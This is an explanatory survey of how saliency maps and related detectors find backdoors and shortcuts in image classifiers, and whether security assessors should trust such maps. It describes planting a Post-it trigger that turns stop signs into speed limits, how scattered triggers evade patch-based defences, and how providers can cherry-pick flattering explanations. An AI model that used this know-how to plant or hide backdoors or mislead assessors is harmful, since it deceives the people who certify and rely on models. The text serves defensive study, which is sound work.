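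Maps also cannot show that a model has no shortcuts. Experts looked at maps for every class in PASCAL VOC and still missed the blue padding, and none of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred backgrounds. Direct tests have limits too, since the detective networks can find only the kinds of shortcut they check for, and an external hospital may share the original one's shortcuts. But a direct test can give evidence about a specific shortcut. If swapping the markers on a representative sample of X-rays leaves the diagnoses unchanged, the user has evidence that the model does not rely on markers. If a set of maps shows nothing suspicious, the model may be sound, the shortcut may be invisible on a heatmap, or none of the images may have contained it.

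## Using saliency maps to find backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. The model works normally unless the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, in which case it gives the output the attacker wants. A backdoor resembles an accidental shortcut, such as reliance on a hospital's marker, except that an attacker can choose a trigger nobody will think to look for.

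*BadNets* (2017) demonstrates the attack on networks that recognise traffic signs. The researchers added a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, to the bottom of stop signs in the training images and labelled those signs as speed limits. When the trained network saw stop signs with the square, it classified more than 90 per cent of them as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. An ordinary test set would not reveal this fault, because its stop signs have no yellow squares.

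Someone looking for a backdoor may be inspecting an image or a model. In the first case, they may have a photograph of a stop sign that the classifier has just misread as a speed limit sign. The photograph contains the trigger, so a faithful map for "speed limit" should mark the yellow square. Someone inspecting a model before using it usually has only clean images. A saliency map explains the output for one image, so the map of a clean stop sign can't mark the yellow square, which isn't in the image.

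### Finding a dominant patch in a suspicious image

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, designed a detector for attacks that change one connected part of a picture and work on many different pictures. The yellow square is an attack of this kind. The detector works roughly as follows:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and cut out the region that dominates it.
2. Paste this region onto a set of clean pictures and count how many of them the classifier now puts in the suspicious class.
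3. Paste a meaningless pattern of the same shape onto the same pictures, to check whether the classifier fails merely because something is covering them.
4. Flag the image if its region changes many more answers than regions from clean images do, and the meaningless pattern does little harm.

If pasting a yellow square onto 100 other signs makes the classifier label 90 of them as speed limits, the square is clearly suspicious, whereas pasting the rim of an ordinary sign would change few labels. The Grad-CAM map is used only to choose a region, and pasting that region onto other images tests it, much as DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers on X-rays by swapping them. The map can therefore be somewhat inaccurate as long as the region includes enough of the trigger to change the labels.

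Chou and colleagues report that the detector performs competitively against both backdoors and adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Because the detector flags both, a flagged image does not prove that the model has a backdoor. The researchers also found the detector robust to attackers who designed patches to defeat its components.

*Februus* (2019) describes a defence that cleans every incoming image without checking whether it is suspicious. It uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region, removes that region, and uses a generative network to fill the gap with an estimate of what was there. If the region was a trigger, the classifier receives a stop sign without the square, and if it was part of the sign, the repaired picture should still look enough like a stop sign. Across four datasets, the defence reduced the attack's success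 rate from 100 per cent to nearly 0, with no loss of accuracy on the cleaned images.

Both defences rely on the trigger being a compact patch, but an attacker can choose another shape. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, compared a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels with one of nine pixels scattered at random. Scattering the pixels raised the success rate of the *BadNets* attack from 72.4 to 97.6 per cent. Two stronger attacks fell from 100 per cent but stayed above 94 per cent. Attackers may therefore lose little by avoiding compact triggers, which Grad-CAM is best suited to find.

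Pang and colleagues also measured how much a trigger changes a classifier's Grad-CAM maps. They compared maps of 100 pictures with and without an opaque trigger, for a clean model and a backdoored one. The table gives the average difference per pixel.

| Class that the map explains | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The picture's original class | 0.08% | 0.63% |
| The attacker's target class | 0.12% | 8.52% |

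For the target class, the trigger changed the backdoored model's maps about 70 times as much as the clean model's. The paper calls this promising but leaves open whether an attacker could adapt the backdoor to hide the difference. The comparison also uses the same picture without the trigger, which a defender would not normally have. Because the measurement averages over all pixels, it shows that the maps changed but not that they highlighted the trigger.

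### Using a planted trigger as the right answer

Researchers who plant a trigger know where it is and that it causes the wrong output, so they can check whether a saliency map highlights it.

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted visible patches in 36 models and tested seven saliency methods on 100 photographs. Earlier sections did not describe two of these methods, feature ablation and LIME. Feature ablation divides the picture into a fixed grid and removes one block at a time. LIME hides many random combinations of regions, records the classifier's outputs, fits a linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the attributions.

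For each map, a program drew a box around the highlighted area. The researchers measured the box's overlap with the trigger on a scale from 0 to 1. They then replaced the pixels inside the box with those from the original photograph and recorded the recovery rate, which is how often the classifier returned to the correct class. The table shows overlap followed by recovery rate for a grey square 40 pixels wide, placed at random.

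| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46, 0.89 | 0.40, 0.55 | 0.67, 0.94 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53, 0.81 | 0.52, 0.65 | 0.59, 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.63, 0.91 | 0.26, 0.61 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.60, 0.82 | 0.54, 0.73 |
| Occlusion | 0.27, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.32 | 0.28, 0.62 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42, 0.53 | 0.34, 0.67 | 0.43, 0.68 |
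| LIME | 0.35, 0.89 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.36, 0.88 |

No method was best on every network. Grad-CAM usually covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50 but marked only a small part of it on VGG-16 and AlexNet. This is consistent with how Grad-CAM averages gradients, which does no harm in a ResNet but can make it highlight the wrong regions in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. It had the best recovery rate for 14 of the 18 models with several triggers each. However, larger boxes tend to get higher recovery rates, and a box around the whole photograph would restore it completely. For 20-pixel-wide triggers of different shapes in the corner, LIME's recovery rate was 1.00 on all three networks, but its overlap was only 0.17 or 0.18. A box that contained the whole trigger and had an overlap of 0.18 would be more than five times the trigger's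 area. Such a box is good enough to remove the trigger, but less useful for showing someone what it is.

Large triggers were harder to remove. On VGG-16, the recovery rate for gradient maps fell from 0.73 to 0.24 as a square trigger in the corner grew from 20 to 60 pixels wide. The maps marked the edges of the large square but missed its middle, and what remained after removal was often enough to activate the backdoor. A defence like *Februus* may therefore have to remove nearly all of a trigger to work.

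### Can the methods beat an edge detector?

A grey square on a photograph has sharp edges, so a method that traces edges might mark it regardless of what the network has learned. Guided Grad-CAM tends to draw edges, which could explain part of its good overlap with the square. Lin and colleagues did not include an edge detector for comparison.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did. They planted 12 backdoors of three types in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

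- Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog".
- Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of jaguar fur.
- Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada".

They tested 16 attribution methods on the patches only, using 100 photographs with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Each patch was 64 pixels wide, with a blurred border so that the network couldn't just learn to look for a sharp edge. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

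Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than it on average, but the rest, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. These results are discouraging because the task was easier than a real investigation. The researchers supplied pictures that contained the trigger, and networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

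However, the scores may be unfairly low for methods that give each pixel its own sign. Suppose a map is zero everywhere outside the patch, and inside it half of the pixels have the value 1 and half have −1. Every non-zero attribution is on the trigger, yet the correlation with the mask is 0 because the positive and negative values cancel. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 1. Occlusion is less affected because it hides whole blocks at a time and tends to give neighbouring pixels similar values.

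Occlusion's success also contrasts with its poor results for randomly placed squares in Lin and colleagues' study. They used default settings and explain that occlusion can miss a trigger that does not line up with the positions of its sliding window. On VGG-16 with a square 60 pixels wide, the overlap was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner and 0.10 when it was placed at random. Anyone using an occlusion map to rule out a patch therefore needs to check the window's size and step first.

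### Faint triggers and triggers that cover the whole picture

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) studied less obvious triggers in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (BackX). They tested nine methods, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. One kind of trigger was a fixed watermark blended into the picture. The other was invisible, and a separate network generated a different one to suit each picture.

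For each map, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels of the triggered picture with pixels from the clean version. If a map is good, replacing a few pixels should be enough to stop the attack. For the watermark, they also measured what share of the trigger's pixels were among the map's highest-ranked pixels.

With the watermark at half strength, pixel-level methods generally did better than Grad-CAM. Gradient methods were best on the small photographs, and integrated gradients and its variants were best on the traffic signs and more consistent across datasets. Multiplying Grad-CAM by a pixel-level gradient improved it on all three datasets.

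Making the watermark more visible did not help the methods locate it, so a trigger that is obvious to a person may be no easier for a saliency method to find than a faint one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network learns a clear trigger easily and so needs less fine adjustment to respond to it.

Pixel-level methods also did well at disabling the invisible triggers, and Grad-CAM was competitive, but this was partly because the triggers were fragile. On ImageNet, replacing random pixels was enough to stop the attack, so the researchers left that dataset out of this test. The result also does little to help a person looking at a heatmap. If the trigger covers the whole picture, a correct map may spread its attributions just as widely, with no patch that stands out.

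Even after a successful replacement, the evidence for the correct class did not always return. All nine methods were better at lowering the attacker's class score than at restoring the correct class score. Suppose the attacker's class scores 2 on the clean picture and 10 with the trigger, while the correct class scores 9 and 3. If the replacement changes the scores to 4 for the attacker's class and 6 for the correct class, it has removed three quarters of the trigger's effect on the attacker's class but only half of its effect on the correct class.

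How a map was prepared made a considerable difference. Gradient methods consistently did better when the researchers dropped the signs of the map's values, which supports the concern about Casper and colleagues' scores. Whether it was better to explain class scores or probabilities depended on the method. Yang and colleagues chose these settings on the same benchmark they then used to rank the methods, so the ranking shows what the methods can do when someone already knows where the triggers are.

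### What clean images can reveal about a model

With no triggered picture to examine, the question is whether a dormant backdoor leaves any trace on clean ones. It need not. Suppose a backdoor adds the following term to the score for "speed limit", where a, b and c are the brightnesses of three pixels:

10 × ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

When all three pixels are white, the term adds 10 to the score. When their brightnesses add up to less than 2, both the term and its gradient are 0. If all clean pictures are dark at these pixels, the model's gradient and integrated gradients maps for those pictures will be the same with or without the backdoor, so looking at more clean pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

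Methods that inspect a model with clean images therefore work only if the backdoor is less neatly separated from the rest of the network than this one. They compute attributions for many images and for classes the model did not predict, then use a program to look for unusual patterns.

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) generates heatmaps for each output class. A class with a backdoor is supposed to produce heatmaps that are unusually sparse, smooth and persistent (similar from picture to picture). The program measures these three properties and looks for a class that stands out. In tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs, it did much better than Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches for triggers.

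*NeuronInspect* did worse in an independent comparison. Pang and colleagues tested it and Neural Cleanse against eight attacks, using an anomaly index that measures how far the attacked class lies from the median class, relative to the usual spread. A value above 2 counts as an alarm. *NeuronInspect* scored between 0.41 and 1.28, so it missed all eight attacks, while Neural Cleanse detected six. *NeuronInspect* was faster, taking 46 seconds per model compared with about half an hour for Neural Cleanse. The attacks and datasets differed from those in the original paper, so the heatmap features may work only for certain backdoors.

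Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, use attributions for neurons instead of pixels. They found that the neurons responsible for a backdoor often respond to ordinary features of the target class as well, and so are partly active on clean pictures. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on clean pictures and choose a class that it did not predict. Compute how much each neuron in the second-to-last layer contributes to that class's score, and average the results over the pictures.
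2. Rank the neurons by this average. Force the highest-ranked ones to a very strong activation, a few at a time, and record how the model's accuracy on clean pictures falls.
3. Repeat this for every class. If one class has a backdoor, a few neurons should be enough to make accuracy collapse, because activating them has the same effect as the trigger.
4. Give all the accuracy curves to a second network, which has learned from hundreds of other models to tell backdoored ones from clean ones.

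The attributions are used only to choose which neurons to activate, and nobody has to interpret them. The evidence then comes from testing the model directly, as in *SentiNet*.

Sikka and colleagues evaluated the method on four collections of models, three of them from TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Cassandra, another detector, examines how a model responds to adversarial changes that work on many pictures.

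| Collection of models | Neuron attributions (integrated gradients) | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Round 2 was harder than round 1 because it had more network designs and more kinds of trigger. Besides coloured polygons, its triggers included photo filters that alter the whole picture. The attribution method scored 0.83 for polygons and 0.65 for filters. It scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on pictures of every class, but 0.55, barely better than guessing, when the trigger worked on pictures of only one class. An attacker who only needs stop signs to be classified as speed limit signs would have no reason to affect other signs.

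The choice of attribution method mattered little. Replacing integrated gradients with gradient times activation changed the score by 0.01 on the first three collections. This is expected because only a linear layer separates these neurons from the class scores, and the two methods agree on a linear function when the baseline is zero. On round 3, gradient times activation scored 0.66, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients. Sikka and colleagues attribute the drop to the adversarial training of those models, but repeated runs differed by 0.03 to 0.04, so chance may explain part of it.

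The paper does not compare the attributions with a simpler way of choosing neurons, such as the size of their weights, so the results show that the whole procedure can detect backdoors, but not how much the attributions add. Training the detector also requires hundreds of labelled models similar to the suspicious one.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion addresses the lack of a triggered picture by trying to construct one. The program adds a pattern p to a clean picture x through a mask m, which has values from 0 to 1 and determines where and how strongly the pattern appears:

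x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

For each class, Neural Cleanse adjusts a mask m and a pattern p until adding the pattern to clean pictures makes the classifier put most of them in that class, while keeping the mask as small as possible. Getting a classifier to label an arbitrary traffic sign as a speed limit normally takes a large change to the picture. If changing a few pixels is enough for one class but not for the others, that class probably has a backdoor.

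The search can find the three-pixel backdoor that clean images could not reveal. If it happens to try a pattern in which the three pixels' brightnesses add up to 2.1, the term becomes 1 and the gradient is 10 for each pixel, so the next steps brighten all three. If the starting pattern is dark, the gradient is 0 and doesn't indicate which pixels to change, so the search may need several attempts.

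A recovered pattern may differ from the real trigger. For a *BadNets* trigger of nine pixels, Neural Cleanse found a mask with a total size of about five pixels, and its overlap with the true position was 0.55. This is enough to flag a possible backdoor, but it may not reveal what trigger the attacker used.

Casper and colleagues tested how well people could identify triggers from such patterns. They compared nine tools that synthesise or search for features without using a triggered picture. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to choose the correct trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. On average, people chose correctly no more than half of the time with any single tool, and no tool worked for the triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. TABOR, a trigger inversion method based on Neural Cleanse, was among the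 least helpful. People did best with pictures from all nine tools together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that these tools "do more with less" than attribution methods, which struggled even when given pictures that contained the trigger. But their two experiments measure different things, because the researchers scored the attribution maps with a formula and the other tools by people's answers. Someone shown a photograph with a smiley face pasted on it might well identify the trigger without any map. The clearer advantage of searching for features is that it can be done before an attack takes place.

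### The outcome of the TrojAI programme

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of TrojAI, a program that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. Neither of the two main strategies that emerged for detecting backdoors relies on a person reading heatmaps.

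Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast and worked best on smaller models when the teams had a reference set of similar models. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect. Trigger inversion needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

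Attributions were still used, but in a smaller role. The report's chapter on trigger inversion includes work on anomalies in attention and attribution patterns from SRI, where Sikka and colleagues developed their detector.

The success of trigger inversion in TrojAI does not contradict TABOR's poor results in Casper and colleagues' survey, because the tasks were different. A detector only has to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, and an inaccurate copy of the trigger can be enough for that, whereas people in the survey had to recognise what the trigger was.

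TrojAI also found that models can develop vulnerabilities without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker who discovers such a shortcut may be able to exploit it as they would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues note that this makes the distinction between a flawed model and a sabotaged one less clear, and that some of the programme's methods can also help find ordinary safety flaws.

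A natural trojan would complicate an investigation based on saliency maps. Suppose a map highlights a yellow patch on a misclassified stop sign, and pasting the patch onto other signs changes their labels too. The investigator then knows that the patch can control the model's output, but the model may have learned to respond to the patch from yellow stickers that happened to be in its training photographs. To find out whether someone planted the backdoor, the investigator would have to examine the training data or the model's history.

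## Whether security assessors should rely on saliency maps

A security assessor has to decide whether a model is safe enough to approve, often using material from the company seeking approval. Researchers disagree about whether an assessor should accept saliency maps and other post-hoc explanations as evidence, though few dispute that these can help developers improve a model.

In its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) questions whether assessors can use explanation methods securely and reliably, given the methods' limitations. It considers the methods useful for research and for improving models in industry. BSI wrote the paper partly for experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act, the European Union's law on the safety of AI systems.

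Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a summary by a German industry association, names two of the problems that BSI raises: different methods can disagree, and explanations can be manipulated. Either problem matters more to an assessor, who may approve a faulty model because of a misleading map, than to a developer, who loses some time. BSI's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the office's work, explains that auditors need reliable test criteria, methods and tools before they can issue security certificates.

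However, BSI has not ruled out explanations. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a set of slides from November 2025, still lists techniques that make AI systems explainable as part of BSI's research on assessment.

Saliency methods can produce different maps for the same image and classifier. *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, a white paper by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues from Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes, shows six maps of one butterfly photograph, all for the same classifier. The maps were made with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and a version of SHAP, and some of them differ noticeably. The methods measure different things, so these differences don't prove that only one map is right. But if one map marks the butterfly and another marks the leaf behind it, an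 assessor needs a reason to prefer one other than that it looks better.

### When the provider of the map wants a pass

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the value of an explanation depends on whether the person who produces it and the person who receives it want the same thing. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging a model, both want the most accurate explanation. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict, even if nobody has hacked anything. The standard example is a bank that must explain a loan refusal to a customer who may challenge it as discriminatory.

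The conflict matters because one decision can have many defensible explanations. Suppose a bank's model multiplies two values. One is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain neighbourhood and 0 otherwise. The bank refuses the loan if the product is 1. An applicant with both values at 1 asks for an explanation, and the bank uses integrated gradients. As with the product of two pixels earlier, the answer depends on the baseline, which here is another applicant:

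| Applicant used as the baseline | Attribution of the missed payment | Attribution of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, other neighbourhood | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| No missed payment, same neighbourhood | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment, other neighbourhood | 0 | 1 |

All three answers are correct for their baselines. Developers looking for bias could compute all of them and would soon notice the effect of the neighbourhood. A bank that fears a lawsuit has a reason to report only the answer that attributes the whole refusal to the missed payment. The applicant would then not learn that the bank would have lent to someone with the same missed payment who lived in another neighbourhood.

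Bordt and colleagues conclude that such ambiguity lets the provider choose a convenient explanation in a way no one can detect. Providers have the same freedom with images. Wall and colleagues, for example, found well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for one vision transformer and one photograph.

A provider may also be able to choose among models. Sebastian Vollmer's team at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has studied this practice, which it calls "X-hacking", according to the German science news service idw. Models that predict correctly can have completely different explanations, so someone who trains many models automatically can pick the one whose explanation fits the story they want to tell. An assessor could not prevent this by insisting on a particular explanation method, because the provider chooses the model before the assessor computes the explanation.

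### Testing the decision instead of the explanation

Bordt and colleagues think an assessor achieves little by checking the provider's explanation. An assessor who has only the decision and the explanation can at best check that the two are consistent, and all three explanations of the loan refusal would pass. To find out more, the assessor has to run the model on other inputs, and an assessor who can do that can test the decisions directly. Running the same application with a different neighbourhood changes the refusal to an approval, which exposes the problem whichever baseline the bank chose.

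This argument is strongest for the data that Bordt and colleagues analyse, tables of personal details such as age and income. An assessor who is concerned about discrimination can see from the column names which values to change. Photographs are harder to test because features such as a hospital marker aren't labelled in the input. If the assessor divides a photograph into 196 patches, covering each patch once takes 196 runs, and covering every pair takes another 19,110. Even then, covering patches would not reveal the effect of a blurred background or a different scanner. A saliency map can suggest where to start, so it is useful even to someone with full access to the model, though it is redundant as evidence once the assessor has done the direct test.

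Bordt and colleagues also accept that someone who deploys a black-box model will always have some discretion. They argue that if society is unwilling to allow any, the only solution is to forbid such models for that use and require models that are directly interpretable or otherwise constrained. That would be a major loss for image recognition, where deep networks have been so successful.

### The case for maps as additional evidence

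Fresz and colleagues view explanation methods more favourably, based partly on interviews with 15 experts from companies, testing and certification bodies, and applied research institutes. Interviewees reported that these methods had helped them find errors in existing systems, check during development whether a model was plausible, and understand their data better. Some argued that this justifies using the methods in safety work, which aims to find problems before they cause harm. An error found with a heatmap in the laboratory is also much cheaper to fix than one found in a field test.

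Even the interviewees who supported the methods wanted human examiners to use them, and did not want certification automated. Others expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because rules already exist, as they do for medical devices, or because the methods are not robust and complete enough. From the interviews, Fresz and colleagues rate the potential of explanations as high for finding biases and errors but low for making reliable statements about a system's safety. They think explanations can serve as additional evidence, but say there is no guarantee that a model is free of bias.

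This is close to BSI's position, though more optimistic in tone. In both, the methods are useful for development but not a reliable basis for approval. The remaining disagreement is about whether an imperfect method should have any place in an assessment. An assessor can reasonably use one to look for faults, because a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to test it, but using it to certify that there are no faults is much riskier.

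The white paper *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025), from the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, treats explanation mainly as an engineering tool. It recommends research on instruments for inspecting and controlling large models, and on standard toolkits for correcting a model without retraining it. Such a toolkit would make errors in a saliency map less serious, because engineers could run the model again to check whether the correction had worked.

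BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI*, an English summary from a Berlin research institute, adds that users can learn which factors influenced a bank's credit decision. Bordt and colleagues use the same situation to show why explanations fail. An explanation could help a customer who trusts the bank and wants to qualify next time, but it gives much weaker protection to a customer who suspects discrimination.

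Explanation methods can still help when the parties have opposing interests. Fresz and colleagues mention one of the first court cases about liability for AI decisions, in which such methods helped investigate whether the hotel search site Trivago had deliberately misrepresented how its algorithm worked. A court can order a company to provide access and can hear experts from both sides, but neither safeguard exists when a company only attaches a heatmap to its application for a certificate.

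### Evidence that nobody checks

Interviewees told Fresz and colleagues that certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but assume that the evidence itself is correct and have no established procedure for checking it. This is a further difficulty with using saliency maps in certification, because a manufacturer that relies on explanation methods could submit false evidence by accident as well as on purpose. For example, a company could submit in good faith a Grad-CAM map of a VGG-16 network that highlights a region the network cannot use.

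If assessors relied on a saliency map, someone would have to take responsibility for it. Fresz and colleagues doubt that manufacturers can guarantee the map's correctness with current methods. If certifiers have to check how the manufacturer produced it, they will need detailed knowledge of both the model and the explanation method. Some interviewees described this as replacing one black box with two.

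A saliency map also doesn't provide the kind of number that safety standards often require. ISO 26262, a standard for the electronics in cars, sets a maximum failure probability for random faults. Fresz and colleagues explain that a neural network's errors would have to count as random under this standard because nobody can trace their causes. But they add that the same opacity makes it impossible to show that the network stays below the limit.

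Direct testing can put an upper limit on how often one specific fault occurs. Suppose an assessor swaps the hospital markers on 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays and no diagnosis changes. If swapping markers changed 0.1 per cent of diagnoses, the chance of seeing no changes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that swapping markers changes fewer than 0.1 per cent of diagnoses for X-rays like those in the sample. The assessor could not derive such a limit from 3,000 heatmaps that highlight no markers without separate evidence of how often the method misses a marker that affects the diagnosis.

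The limit applies only while conditions stay the same. Fresz and colleagues note that even a change of lighting in a factory can stop a camera-based inspection system from working properly, and that an assessment can become outdated if a system keeps learning after approval.

Official guidance doesn't yet settle which explanations an assessor should accept. Fresz and colleagues read Article 13 of the AI Act as requiring transparency and explainability, but found no concrete standards for meeting it. Bordt and colleagues had read the draft of that article more narrowly, as requiring enough transparency for users to interpret the output but not necessarily an explanation in the technical sense. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-3 covers explainability, but according to Fresz and colleagues it only defines terms.

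BSI has also published a catalogue of tests for AI in finance. According to *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*, a description by the consultancy d-fine, the catalogue contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness, fairness, and transparency and traceability. Transparency is only one part of the assessment, so a convincing explanation would not make up for a failed robustness test.

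### Could robust explanations become a defence?

In *SoK* (2024), a survey of explanation methods under attack, Noppel and Wressnegger are more hopeful about the long term. They agree that current methods are not robust against manipulation, but argue that explanations could become an effective tool for detecting attacks on models, including backdoors, if researchers could make methods that an adversary can't mislead.

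Researchers have not settled what "robust" should mean. Noppel and Wressnegger found that different researchers use the same phrase for different properties, so they arrange the possible meanings in a hierarchy. They define each meaning as a pair of conditions and measure distances both between inputs and between explanations.

Two simple requirements illustrate how definitions of robustness can differ. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two images and D(x, x′) the distance between their maps:

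- **Stability:** if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(x, x′) ≤ δ. Images that are nearly the same must have nearly the same map.
- **Sensitivity to the label:** if the classifier gives x and x′ different labels, then D(x, x′) > δ. A change of label must always be visible in the map.

Two reasonable requirements for saliency maps conflict. Stability requires images closer together than ε to have maps at most δ apart, which protects a user from a map that changes for no good reason. Sensitivity to the label requires images with different labels to have maps more than δ apart, which helps a user notice that something has changed the classifier's answer. But a classifier has to switch from one label to another somewhere, so some pairs of images closer together than ε have different labels, and their maps cannot meet both requirements.

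The contradiction disappears if stability is required only across images with the same label. Fresz and colleagues describe continuity in roughly this way. In their example, a map should hardly change when noise is added to an image without changing the prediction. Noppel and Wressnegger also warn that notions of robustness may conflict when adversaries have different aims. A certificate that called a method "robust" would therefore mean little unless it stated the exact property and the size of the changes it covered.

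They also distinguish two ways a changed model can resemble the original. It can have nearly the same accuracy, or it can give the same answers on nearly all inputs, including the same mistakes. Suppose two models each classify 950 of 1,000 test images correctly. If their mistakes are on different images, they agree on only 900. Agreement is the stricter test, but neither test shows whether the models' maps are similar. An assessor who wants to apply conclusions from one model's maps to the model in use therefore can't rely on similar test results and has to establish that the two are the same model, for example by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the files.

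Robustness to attack would remove one of BSI's objections to saliency maps, but it wouldn't make the maps faithful. Noppel and Wressnegger treat shortcomings such as incompleteness and inconsistency separately from robustness. Grad-CAM, for example, can credit the wrong region even without an adversary.

Security assessors can more realistically hope to use saliency maps for inspecting a suspicious image than for approving a model. If an image contains a trigger, a faithful and robust map should mark it, and a program could then test the marked region as *SentiNet* does. A clean image contains no trigger, so even a good method can't mark one.

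### How much a clean map should reassure an assessor

How much a map with nothing suspicious on it should reassure an assessor depends on how often a faulty model would produce one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models submitted for approval contain a fault. Suppose also that, when the fault is present in the test images, maps computed by the assessor look suspicious for 80 per cent of the faulty models and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The table compares this case with two less favourable ones.

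| Situation | Faulty models with a clean map | Sound models with a clean map | Chance of a fault after a clean map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor computes one map of an image that shows the fault | 20 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 2.4% |
| Provider computes ten such maps and submits the cleanest | 89 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 9.0% |
| Assessor computes one map, but no test image contains the trigger | 90 of 100 | 810 of 900 | 10% |

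In the best case, a clean map reduces the chance of a fault from 10 to 2.4 per cent, which is useful but hardly proof of safety. If the provider chooses which of ten maps to show, nearly all of that value is lost, because the chance that all ten maps of a faulty classifier look suspicious is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. This assumes that the maps vary independently, but maps from similar methods tend to resemble each other, which would leave the provider less choice. However, a provider can also try many more than ten.

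If no test image contains the trigger, a clean map changes nothing, because faulty and sound models produce clean maps equally often.

Assessors can prevent the provider from choosing the method, settings and test images by fixing them in advance and computing the maps themselves. Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM require access to the model's internal gradients. If the provider only lets assessors submit images and see the answers, they are limited to methods such as occlusion, and they have to trust that the model they are querying is the one customers will get.

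Assessors who run a saliency method themselves can still miss a backdoor if someone else trained the model. Bordt and colleagues judge whether a setting is cooperative by the interests of whoever provides the explanation. A company that inspects a downloaded model before using it both provides and receives the explanation, and it wants an accurate one, so the setting looks cooperative by their definition. But the person who trained the model may have planted a trigger that appears in none of the company's images. The company can still use saliency maps to look for ordinary shortcuts, but to look for a backdoor it needs methods that don't depend on already having the trigger.
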